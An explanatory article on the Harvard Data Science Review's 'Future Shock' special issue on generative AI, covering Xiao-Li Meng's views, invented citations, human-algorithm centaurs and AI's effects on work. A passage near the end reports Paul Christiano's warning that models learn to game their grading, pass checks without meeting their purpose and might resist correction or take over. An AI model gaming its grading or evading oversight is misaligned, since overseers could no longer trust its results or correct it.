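# Xiao-Li Meng and the Harvard Data Science Review's "Future Shock" special issue on generative AI

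## How the special issue came about

"Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution" is a special issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* (HDSR), an academic journal based at Harvard University. It appeared in May 2024, a year and a half after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its contributors wrote about how generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, code and pictures on request, was affecting research, teaching, work and government. Francine Berman, Ralf Herbrich and David Leslie edited the issue. Leslie, a philosopher, signed the opening editorial with the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, HDSR's founding editor-in-chief.

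### Meng and the journal

Meng holds the Whipple V. N. Jones chair of statistics at Harvard. HDSR was the first publication of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, a programme dating from 2017 that joins statistics, computer science and neighbouring fields across the university. The journal launched on 2 July 2019. The *Harvard Business Review* and the *Harvard Law Review* inspired its founders, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Multimedia data science platform launches for readers*. The MIT Press publishes the journal, and it is free to read.

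The founders wanted a research journal, a teaching publication and a popular magazine in one. Meng explained why in MIT News' launch announcement, *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review*. He said the rise of data science had brought hype and misinformation, and he meant to counter both with articles by people ranging from philosophers of ethics and historians of science to AI researchers. The first issue had pieces on AI and one on which of the Beatles wrote which Lennon–McCartney songs. Given this range, it is not very surprising that a philosopher co-edited the journal's issue on generative AI, or that so much of the issue concerns public policy.

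In its first years, HDSR worked mainly by invitation. Meng's colleagues Francesca Dominici and David Parkes ran the journal while he was on sabbatical from July 2021 to December 2022. During 2022, the editorial board largely stopped seeking out articles. When Meng returned, he compared that year's submissions with those of the previous three years, and in a 2023 report he concluded that the journal depended on its board to find material. The board's efforts accounted for more than 60% of the submission pipeline. In the same report, he promised special issues on generative AI, climate change and data privacy.

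ChatGPT came out in November 2022, just before Meng's return, and he first tried it the following March. So the plan for an issue on generative AI took shape while Meng, the journal's editor-in-chief, was restarting its search for articles and learning about the technology himself.

### The technology in question

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or sound in response to a request. ChatGPT's answers come from a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text by having it predict what comes next. To write, the trained model computes which continuations are likely given the text so far, adds one small piece, and repeats. Learning to predict text well is enough to enable an LLM to summarise, translate, answer questions and write programs.

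An LLM is a kind of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. That is partly why the editors could hope to cover exams, office work and international law in one issue. People can use the same model, with modest changes, in all three areas, and its faults can appear in each of them.

The first fault academics noticed was hallucination, when a model presents a false statement as fact. LLMs generate likely continuations of text, which may not be true. An LLM asked for a list of someone's publications may give a plausible title, a real journal and exact page numbers for an article that does not exist, as Meng found when he asked for a list of his own.

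### Toffler's idea and why the editors borrowed it

The title comes from *Future Shock*, a 1970 book by the American writer Alvin Toffler. He used the phrase for the disorientation people suffer when change arrives faster than they can adapt to it. He modelled the idea on culture shock, but thought future shock was worse because travellers who feel lost abroad can go home, while people disoriented by changes in their own society can't return to the society they knew.

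The book sold six million copies within five years, according to The New York Review of Books. The magazine's reviewer found it surprisingly dense for a bestseller, with a theory of history that runs from the beginnings of agriculture through "super-industrial" society to the information age. *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler*, an essay Zócalo Public Square published after Toffler's death in 2016, describes the book as a sober diagnosis despite its sensational title, and concludes that he was right about the condition but wrong about the solution.

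The phrase "future shock" suited 2023. Marshall recalls in *Universities must promote AI augmentation, not automation* that most academics had been struggling since ChatGPT's launch to protect the integrity of teaching and assessment, while university leaders worried about threats to their institutions as a whole. An editorial in another data science journal that year, *How Can IJDS Authors, Reviewers, and Editors Use (and Misuse) Generative AI?*, described the public mood as a mix of excitement, fear, optimism and dread. Rules about authorship and examinations had rested on the assumption that writing a competent page of prose took effort. That assumption failed within a few months, much faster than a university can rewrite its regulations.

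Still, the borrowed term does not fit perfectly. Toffler was describing a state that people are in, so evidence for it would have to show that people are anxious or disoriented because of change. The HDSR editors were mostly concerned with institutions that move more slowly than the technology, judging by the questions they put to the public in December 2023. A legislature can fall far behind without citizens feeling disoriented, and citizens can feel disoriented even when the legislature keeps up.

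Toffler and the HDSR editors also differ on who should adapt. Toffler wrote that to avert future shock, the individual must become "infinitely more adaptable and capable than ever before", a line quoted in *Future shock*, a Mainebiz column on AI and the Luddites. The HDSR editors asked about members of the public too, but listed them after policymakers, regulators and civil society organisations.

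While the special issue was in preparation, a University of Minnesota talk borrowed its title, *Future Shock*. The talk's abstract describes it as still under debate whether generative AI amounts to a future shock. The speaker then turned to narrower questions, such as whether generative AI is to some degree intelligent and what "individual privacy" can mean once such systems exist, and predicted that the findings "may not be shocking".

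### From open call to publication

Work on the issue was under way by the summer of 2023. Meng's Harvard colleague Lucas Janson had started a reading group on what generative AI meant for statistics, which met from June to August and covered writing code and text, making charts, searching the literature and measuring uncertainty. Meng joined the team for a session on available tools, in part because he could draw on HDSR's editorial board, which was then organising the special issue. He mentioned this in his column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, written that August or soon after, where he also gave the issue's full title, called it "the first open call from HDSR" and urged his readers to submit.

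The open call was a real change for a journal that had worked by invitation, since anyone with something to say about generative AI could now propose a contribution. The editors may also have invited people, as the well-known names in the issue suggest. HDSR has sought contributions publicly since then too, for example in its *Call for Papers* (2025) for a special issue on digital twins, which are computer models that track a particular physical object or system.

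The three editors had different backgrounds. Berman is a computer scientist who directed public interest technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Herbrich was managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, Germany, and its professor of artificial intelligence and sustainability. Leslie directed research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute in London and was a professor at Queen Mary University of London. Meng publicised the call, hosted the public discussion and co-signed the editorial.

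That discussion was an hour-long panel on Zoom on 14 December 2023, with Meng as host and the three editors as panellists. UMass Amherst (2023) announced it nine days beforehand with four questions:

- How far do recent advances in foundation models and generative AI expose society to future shock?
- Is the accelerating pace putting new, and possibly unsustainable, pressure on the norms of research, teaching, scholarship and academic publishing?
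- What is the hasty industrialisation of these technologies doing to social, cultural, economic, political and legal institutions?
- How can policymakers, regulators, civil society organisations and the public respond quickly and effectively to the risks?

The wording of the questions favours a critical view of generative AI. "Hasty" is already a judgement, and the organisers assumed that the risks were far-reaching. None of the questions was about benefits. The editors left open whether "future shock" was the right description, but someone who thought generative AI was good for science overall would have had to object to the questions before answering them. Leslie's university took a somewhat more balanced approach the following June, when it asked a panel on AI policy how the risks should be weighed against possible gains for people, society and the planet.

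At the time of the December panel, the editors planned to publish the issue in January 2024, according to the notes to the recording by Meng and Berman (2024) in *Future Shock*. The notes also include a caution that the discussion reflects the state of AI at the time of the event. The issue came out in May as the journal's Special Issue 5. Its editorial, by Leslie and Meng (2024), has the same title as the issue.

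The four-month delay was not unusual for academic publishing, but it mattered more here because generative AI was changing quickly. When Meng compared versions of ChatGPT in August 2023, he had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In May 2024, the month the issue was published, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could take in and produce speech and images as well as text. Meng evidently thought it a landmark, because he named it in the title of his August editorial on the journal's first five years, *From COVID-19 to GPT-4o* (Meng, 2024). Contributors who answered the 2023 call were therefore describing a technology that had already changed by the time their papers appeared. Claims in the issue about what the models could not do have probably aged faster than claims about who controlled them or who was liable for them.

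The podcast had the same problem, because its opinions were already more than five months old when it came out. HDSR released the episode, Harvard Data Science Review's *Future Shock* (2024), on 31 May 2024. It covers what generative AI is and what it can and cannot do. The episode comes from the webinar, with Meng as host and Berman, Herbrich and Leslie as guests.

The editors and their colleagues kept using the theme after publication. On 20 June 2024 Queen Mary University of London and HDSR held an event in London to launch the issue's Policy Forum, a set of short opinion pieces. According to the university's account, the organisers were still asking whether generative AI had "triggered 'future shock'". HDSR also held a day of talks called *AI and Data Science*. One session, again titled "Future Shock", was on how generative AI had set off a worldwide crisis in AI policy and governance,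 a wording that assumes there was a crisis. Berman moderated another panel the same day, with the statistician David Banks, the computer scientist Michael Jordan, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli and the legal scholar Martha Minow. The journal published that discussion in September as *Amid Advancement, Apprehension, and Ambivalence* (Berman, Banks and colleagues, 2024), in a regular issue rather than the special issue.

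### What the issue contains

The issue's papers on governance include *Future Shock*, a long paper by Leslie and Perini (2024) on what they call an international crisis of AI policy. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2024), a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, discusses how governments might prevent catastrophic risks. He also wrote for the Policy Forum, as did Rachel Coldicutt, Jacob Metcalf and Shmyla Khan. The other large group of subjects is work, research and education, and includes a paper on "centaurs", decision systems that combine a formal algorithm with human intuition.

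Leslie contributed to more of this than anyone else. He co-edited the issue, co-signed the editorial and co-wrote the governance paper that carries the issue's title. He also co-edited the Policy Forum, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Future Shock* (2024). Meng co-signed the editorial too, but he set out his own views on generative AI mostly in other places, where he is not always as worried as the title "Future Shock" suggests.

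## Meng's own view of risk and trust

Meng's longest discussion of ChatGPT is in two 2023 instalments of "The XL-Files", his joke-filled column in the *IMS Bulletin*, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. He dates his first try to 25 February in the first instalment but to March in the second. He asked for a fundraising strategy for HDSR and instantly got eight steps, such as hosting events and applying for grants. None of the ideas was new to him, but he was impressed to get them so fast from a one-line instruction that he would have thought too terse for a human employee. He concluded that the technology would replace some jobs.

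Meng then gave ChatGPT a harder task. He and his co-authors had written eight maxims about statistics for an astrophysics journal. His PhD students, who reviewed the draft without the authors' names on it, recommended rejection and resubmission, mainly because eight maxims were too many. At his request, ChatGPT cut them to four. The result was neat but left out the maxim that all computations are vulnerable to error, which Meng thought critical and often overlooked. He noticed the omission because he had helped write the original list.

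### Bans and collective knowledge

In the second column, Meng compared banning a technology to telling a teenager not to watch an R-rated film. He argued that once the public wants a technology, only a better one can displace it, so people should study generative AI and steer it. Two years later, in *If Statistics Must Die … Let It Go Out with All Its Styles*, Meng (2025) applied similar reasoning to his own profession. He wrote that statisticians can warn people about fast food, "statistical or otherwise", but they look like troublemakers unless they reduce the risks or offer something healthier and equally convenient.

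This is plausible for a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people already use. Some successful bans also fit his rule. Governments phased out CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, partly because manufacturers had substitutes. But Meng assumes a ban covers the whole technology. Steering a technology usually involves forbidding something, and legislators can forbid a single use, as the European Union has done with AI apps that make fake nude pictures.

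Meng's enthusiasm came from the idea that LLMs pool the knowledge of a great many people. He cited a study in which GPT-4 sorted news headlines into positive, negative and neutral to predict the next day's share prices, and he expected AI to replace many of the people who do such sorting. He argued that thirty experts seldom agree quickly, if at all, whereas ChatGPT gives anyone an immediate synthesis of our collective knowledge, "however incomplete or biased". He conceded that the synthesis might lack the depth of diverse human perspectives, but he still thought it reasonable to see "GPT-n" as a superb "wisdom of the crowd", especially as n grows.

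Meng's own best-known statistical result is a reason for caution here. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), he wrote the error of a sample average as a product of three factors:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here n is the number of people who answered, N is the whole population, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. The important factor is ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person responded at all. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ makes an estimate much less accurate when the population is large. In Meng's example, based on the 2016 US presidential election, ρ was −0.005. An estimate from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

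An LLM doesn't compute a survey average, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But people who write a lot online are not a random sample of knowledgeable people, and adding more of their text doesn't change that. For the crowd to get wiser as n grows, developers also have to choose the text better or correct for its biases.

### Asking ChatGPT for his own publications

Meng could check ChatGPT's access to collective knowledge by asking about his own articles, because he knew what he had written. In March 2023 he asked for some of them and got four, all invented, with plausible or even credible titles. On 20 August he gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same request, for "some representative articles by Xiao-Li Meng".

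GPT-3.5 listed five, of which four were right. The fifth was a 1990 article in the journal *Biometrika* that Meng had supposedly written with Alan Gelfand, with whom he has never written anything. No article has that title, and the page numbers straddle two unrelated pieces. GPT-4 listed six and misattributed four. In two cases it swapped one of Meng's real co-authors for another colleague. In a third it credited Meng and Donald Rubin, his doctoral adviser, with a comparison of statistical software that Horton and Lipsitz had written. (Meng's correction has a slip of its own: he dates the article to 2012, but the volume he cites came out in 2001.)

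Meng joked that GPT-4 was a step "forward" only for someone who wanted to pad a list of publications. But the result is very weak evidence for ranking the two models. GPT-3.5 had one error in five articles and GPT-4 had four in six. If both models were equally prone to error, a gap at least that large in either direction would still turn up about 24% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the articles in a list as independent. Meng also reported only one list per model, and ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so a second request could have produced a different list. The types of error differed too, and a real title with the wrong author is easier to track down than an article that never existed.

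A larger test ranked the models in the opposite order. For *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had both models write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4 also made fewer substantive errors when citing real works.

Meng's explanation of the mistakes is more convincing than his comparison. The word "software" appears once in Rubin's long list of titles and never in Meng's, so anyone who knew their work would doubt that they had written an article comparing software packages. To recognize such an article as unlikely, a model has to learn what should be absent. Meng called this "negation learning" and thought it was beyond GPT-4. A model's training data includes many pages that mention Meng and Rubin together, often in connection with multiple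 imputation, a method of filling in missing data, but probably no page stating that they did not write about software. Training does make unseen continuations less likely, since the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, but it provides little information about what is missing from one person's list of titles.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expressed a similar idea mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proved that a model's errors in judging whether statements are valid set a lower limit on its errors in writing. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

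They also blamed the way developers score models, a cause Meng had not considered. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model may therefore have enough information to identify a reference as doubtful and still supply it, because its training rewarded guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost t/(1−t) points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer would lose three points.

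### Invented references and the flood of articles

Invented references remained common in 2025. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews and checked the 176 references. About 20% cited works that did not exist, and almost half of the rest contained errors. The share of invented references was 6% for major depression but nearly 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which are less researched. That fits both Meng's explanation and the mathematics, since the model was trained on less text about those subjects. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer systems can search for a reference before giving it, so the figures don't measure what a careful user would get today.

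Meng worried most about people exploring unfamiliar subjects, who cannot spot a false reference as he could. He predicted that unchecked inventions would become training material for later models and, like repeated lies, create "an illusion of truth". Invented references have since got into research papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for 2025. That is about 1% of the papers and a far smaller share of their references. But these papers had passed peer review, and conference papers are the sort of text that developers want for training. Outsiders can't easily establish whether a later model has learned any of the false references, because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

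He also expected the number of academic articles to surge, because few universities give tenure for a small number of good ones. The American Statistical Association, announcing a 2025 panel on AI in publishing, noted that submissions to the preprint server arXiv had risen dramatically in several categories between 2019 and 2023, but this is weak evidence because ChatGPT did not exist for most of those years. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*. They found that researchers whose preprints showed signs of AI writing posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable researchers whose preprints did not. The gap was over 50% on servers for biology and social science. AI may not explain the whole gap, since more productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, but Meng's prediction looks right.

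Meng said only that one hopes quality will not fall as quantity rises. Kusumegi and colleagues found that sophisticated writing used to go with better papers but no longer did once authors used LLMs. This makes reviewing harder just as more papers arrive. Statisticians were already discussing the problem in March 2024, when about 1,000 people attended a three-hour webinar that Lin, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Statistics and AI*. One of the webinar's three panels was about changing the publication process.

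### When to rely on an AI system

By 2025 Meng was using ChatGPT in his own academic writing and reproducing its answers word for word. He did so in a comment on LAMBDA, a system in which several AI agents analyse data for people who are not statisticians. He presented the comment at a statistics conference that summer, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published it in 2026 as *Systems Thinking, Data Minding, and Mindware Agents for Multi-agent Data Analysis Systems*. Meng wrote that, for brainstorming and planning, it would be as silly not to consult ChatGPT as to trust everything it produces.

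He had asked it what a do-it-yourself home improver should consider, and judged the list sensible and, as far as he could tell, free of hallucination. A householder can check such a list by reading it, but checking a list of references takes more work, and checking a data analysis can take more still. Meng doesn't put it this way, but his examples together suggest that it is sensible to rely on the system more when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice.

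Meng's 2023 columns had ended by saying that AI should amplify human intelligence, and his LAMBDA comment turned that idea into a design. He proposed a "data minder", an agent that would ask users, before they start an analysis, who collected the data, why and when, and what had been done to the data since. He gave the example of a study of heatwave warnings that used a city's daily death counts. The researchers never asked whether the counts were of deaths that occurred that day or deaths reported that day. Since reports can arrive weeks late and most heatwaves last less than a week, a warning system that saved many lives could appear to have had almost no effect.

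Meng also proposed "mindware agents", which would prompt users to examine their own reasoning. He reprinted a suggestion from ChatGPT that the agent prompt less as the user improves. The proposal follows from his belief that AI should strengthen people's judgement. He did not run a trial, but one could test the proposal by measuring whether users make fewer mistakes after the prompts stop. A data minder might also hallucinate, as Meng acknowledged, and its users would often be unable to tell.

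### How likely is a disaster?

In his first column, in the spring of 2023, Meng wrote that almost nobody understood the science behind ChatGPT, so nobody could be sure that this "engineering masterstroke" would not cause society a massive stroke. He thought this unlikely, "just as a stroke does not happen to most people", but recommended collective mental exercise to prevent it, much as healthy habits lower the risk of a real stroke.

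The comparison with stroke is odd for a statistician. About one adult in four has a stroke at some point, according to the Global Burden of Disease study's estimate for 2016, and Meng surely did not mean a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. Doctors also know the stroke rate from millions of patients, while there is no such record of societies that adopted LLMs. If the workings of the technology are hidden from almost everyone, as Meng says, that helps explain why the risk is unknown, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

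Judging by their titles, Meng's HDSR editorials from this period address the human role and the significance of the technology more than the chance of catastrophe. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person checks a system's output as it works. The full title of his April editorial, *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop* (Meng, 2023), also puts people behind and above the loop. In August 2024, three months after he co-signed the "Future Shock" editorial, Meng subtitled his review of the journal's first five years "The Groundbreaking Quinquennium for Harvard Data Science Review (and Humanity)".

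He sounded more worried in a summer 2025 interview, which the American Statistical Association's magazine reprinted as Chen (2026), *Statistician 2.0*. Black boxes themselves still didn't worry him. People drive cars without understanding engines, he said, and learn from small mistakes. But with powerful AI "we often don't get a second chance", because errors can be instant, massive and irreversible. He wanted AI developers to adopt the safety culture of chemistry and biology laboratories, where precautions that usually seem excessive prevent rare catastrophes. He also wanted statisticians involved in quality control from the start, and tools for detecting and auditing failures developed alongside the systems, as countries build missile defences alongside missiles.

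These are good proposals, but the car comparison misses that it is harder to know which precautions to take with an LLM. A car's engineers understand its engine even if the driver doesn't. Nobody yet understands an LLM that well, including the people who trained it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more pessimistic than Meng was in 2023. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The dangers Meng describes are mostly errors, which careful people can look for. If systems can pass a check without doing what it was meant to ensure, as Christiano argues, more checks of the same kind might only teach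 them to pass.

Part of the difference is timing, since Meng was writing about GPT-3.5 and Christiano was speaking three and a half years later about much more capable systems. Neither gave a number, and Meng's remark about second chances brings him closer to Christiano than the stroke comparison does. Meng's safety proposals make sense on either view. His opposition to bans depends more on the risk being low, because if a takeover were likely, even an imperfect ban could be worth having if it gave people more time.

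Evidence about how AI models game their grading could help settle the matter. Meng's "unlikely" becomes easier to defend if the gaming stays confined to coding tests and similar tasks, monitors catch it, and it declines as training improves. Christiano's warning gains support if more capable models game their grading more, hide it better and do it in real work, especially if they begin to resist correction. Three years without a takeover would be only moderate evidence against his timing, since a high risk is not a certainty. It would be weaker evidence about the longer term, because the systems of 2029 will not be the ones he was talking about.

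## Contributions on work, research and education

Meng wants AI to amplify human intelligence. Saghafian and Idan (2024) take this idea further in their special issue paper, *Effective Generative AI*, which proposes training human judgement into the algorithm itself. They call the result a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth, and think AI in many fields will most likely develop this way.

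### What a centaur is

The name "centaur" comes from a form of chess in which players may consult computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could do better than a strong computer alone. Saghafian and Idan use the term more narrowly. They compare ordinary collaboration between people and AI to a partnership between two companies, either of which may ignore the other, and a centaur to a merger. Once developers have trained the model to incorporate human judgement, it can often make a prediction without involving anyone else.

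Saghafian and Idan argue that a true centaur must learn from human intuition. Following the psychologists Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman, they define intuition as unconscious pattern recognition. It deserves trust only where people have made the same kind of judgement many times and received reliable feedback. Firefighters often have good intuitions about burning buildings, for example, but investors are much worse at sensing which start-up will succeed.

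The intuition also has to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is the difference between a centaur and most systems with a "human in the loop". In some of those, a person labels examples for the model, but the labels are supposed to be correct answers and not opinions. In others, the machine takes the easy cases and a person takes the hard ones, so neither learns from the other. Saghafian and Idan's "symbiotic learning" feeds fallible opinions into the training and limits how much they count. One simple version has the model minimise

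$$\ell(y, h(x)) + \lambda \, \ell(y^{h}, h(x))$$

Here h(x) is the model's prediction for a case, y is what actually happened, yʰ is what an expert predicted, and ℓ measures the size of an error. The developers choose λ. The expert's prediction has no effect when λ is zero, and the model closely matches it when λ is very high. For example, if a patient did return to hospital (y = 1), the expert had put the risk at 40%, λ is 0.5 and ℓ is the squared error, the best fit for that case alone is 80%. Pulling the prediction away from the actual outcome can help because a single outcome is partly luck, and when there are few cases to learn from, an expert's estimate can be a useful second opinion about the underlying risk.

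### The transplant study

Saghafian's main evidence comes from a study at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, which Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues describe in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*. They trained an algorithm on the records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They also asked 38 clinicians to estimate the risk for up to five patients each, using the same information as the algorithm.

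The survey produced only 125 estimates, for 83 patients, so the researchers fitted a simple formula to the estimates and used it to work out what a typical clinician would probably have estimated for each of the 1,537 patients. They created the centaur by retraining the algorithm with this estimate as an additional input.

Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to one who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

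| Who or what made the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 55.0% |
| Clinicians who had seen the algorithm's estimate | 61.2% |
| Algorithm | 84.0% |
| Centaur | 86.4% |

The clinicians' scores come from the patients in the survey, while the algorithm's and the centaur's come from a separate test set, so the gap between people and machines is approximate. The centaur did modestly better than the algorithm, classifying 88.05% of the test patients correctly compared with the algorithm's 86.75%, or 13 more in every thousand.

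The clinicians' opinions were scarcely better than guessing, and could only help by suggesting how to weigh the facts about a patient together, which an algorithm may fail to work out from 1,537 cases. Dean and colleagues say the clinicians contributed information of their own, but this can't include anything about a patient that the record omits, because the formula that stands in for the clinicians uses six facts, such as age, body mass index and average blood glucose, that the algorithm already had. The clinicians mostly added up familiar risk factors, while the algorithm gave more weight to swings in blood glucose.

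The study is good evidence that experts' habits of weighing facts can help train an algorithm when data are scarce. It did not test whether a doctor who has met the patient notices something missing from the record, which is what most people would mean by a doctor's intuition.

Results for clinicians who saw the algorithm's estimate also differed greatly by specialty. Transplant specialists went from 64.8% to 87.7%, slightly above the centaur, while endocrinologists, who treat hormonal conditions such as diabetes, went only from 50.9% to 52.2%. The specialists moved 54% of the way from their first estimate to the algorithm's, and the endocrinologists moved 26%. Perhaps expertise in transplants helped the specialists see when the algorithm was right. But there were only 12 transplant specialists, who made roughly 40 estimates in total, so the result could easily be luck.

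In a 2022 version of the study, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues estimated that a centaur could cut readmissions by 26.4% and save American hospitals up to $67 million a year. They based the estimate on what doctors said they would do if they knew a patient was at high risk, such as extending the stay or arranging help at home. They did not measure readmissions with the system in use, and the abstract of the later version omits the estimate.

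### Why ChatGPT counts as a centaur

By Saghafian and Idan's definition, ChatGPT is a centaur even when nobody checks its answers. The reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to preferred answers. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

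$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the LLM to produce answers with higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The raters' preferences are the human intuition, and the penalty limits their influence.

Saghafian and Idan don't count a system as a centaur if it learns only from people's explicit reasoning. Writing a good prompt doesn't create a centaur either, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. In a revised copy of the paper, they discuss OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024 that works through a problem in steps before answering. They describe it as trained on reasoning steps that people produced, and say it falls short because those steps are conscious, unlike intuition.

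"Effective Generative AI: The Human-Algorithm Centaur" credits human feedback with too much of the success of LLMs, though feedback did make chatbots much more pleasant to use. The paper's evidence on reasoning includes a comparison in which GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than older GPT models on trick questions. The models differed in many ways besides human feedback, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Since then, developers have achieved large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, with no human opinion involved. The prediction that AI's future belongs to centaurs, systems that combine algorithms with human judgment, looks weakest for those subjects. It is more plausible for summaries, conversation and other tasks where success largely means giving people what they want.

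Saghafian and Idan acknowledge the tension between matching human preferences and performing well. A model that learns to resemble people may pick up their biases, and they cite experiments in which GPT-3 showed three of six well-known human biases in choosing between gambles. They hope that a well-chosen limit on human influence will let a model keep good intuitions and discard bad ones. To set that limit, though, developers need a measure of success other than raters' approval. Developers of the Mayo algorithm could use whether patients came back, but there may be no such measure for career advice.

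### People working alongside AI

Employers and hospitals usually have a looser arrangement in mind, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

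People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, people tended to lower its performance, as most of the Mayo clinicians would have done. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, although few of the experiments involved creative work.

Later medical experiments suggest the same. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors using GPT-4 managed written cases better than doctors using their usual resources, but about as well as GPT-4 alone. For *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%,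 no better than a control group without LLMs.

Newer models are much stronger, but that doesn't solve the problem with combining people and AI. If the AI improves and the person doesn't, the person has fewer chances to help and more chances to overrule a correct answer. Kasparov's observation is now dated because chess programs are so good that a human partner seldom adds anything.

Saghafian and Idan's kind of centaur avoids part of the problem, because training sets how much weight the human opinion gets. But Dean and colleagues' mathematical analysis implies that the centaur's advantage shrinks when the experts' estimates are very poor or closely follow the algorithm's. The strongest argument for keeping a person involved is that the person has information the system can't get, such as what a patient said in the corridor.

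### When automation helps other workers

Workers who do their jobs better with AI don't necessarily benefit. Many economists therefore advise developers to build AI that augments people instead of automating their tasks. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, traced the ambition to automate to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. The writer John Markoff and the economist Daron Acemoglu share his concern, according to an article from the Rotman School of Management.

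Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reject the choice between augmenting and automating in *The Turing Transformation*. They argue that automating one worker's task can make another worker's skills more valuable, and that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks AI takes over. Goldfarb still held this view in a later interview, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*.

In a hypothetical town, 100 cab drivers have memorised the streets and earn $30 an hour. Another 300 people drive just as well but don't know the streets, and they earn $15 an hour in other jobs. Then a navigation app automates route-finding, so all 400 can drive cabs, and competition brings the pay to $20. Ordinary driving is now worth more because the app has replaced the skilled task. The newcomers each gain $5 an hour, while the original drivers each lose $10. Total pay rises from $7,500 to $8,000 an hour, and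 the pay gap between the two groups disappears.

The good outcome depends on how many extra rides people want. If demand were lower and pay fell to $17, the newcomers would still gain and the original drivers would still lose, but total pay would drop to $6,800. The break-even point is $18.75.

Some workers lose nearly everything when their jobs are automated. The Brookings version of *The Turing Transformation*, which was published first, opens with Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker who suspected a telephone operator of diverting his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. He invented an automatic switch, and a job that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans almost vanished. Callers benefited, but this did little to help the operators.

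*Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) describes another way inequality can fall. In its model, robots replace low-skill workers and AI replaces high-skill ones. AI narrows the pay gap if it is a closer substitute for high-skill workers than for low-skill workers, and the gap could then close mainly because the better-paid earn less. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish between AI that speeds up a task, AI that simplifies it and AI that automates it. In the cab example, automating one task simplified the whole job, which let newcomers in.

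There is some evidence that AI helps beginners catch up. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development.

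### What happened to programmers' output

Programmers are useful to study because they adopted generative AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

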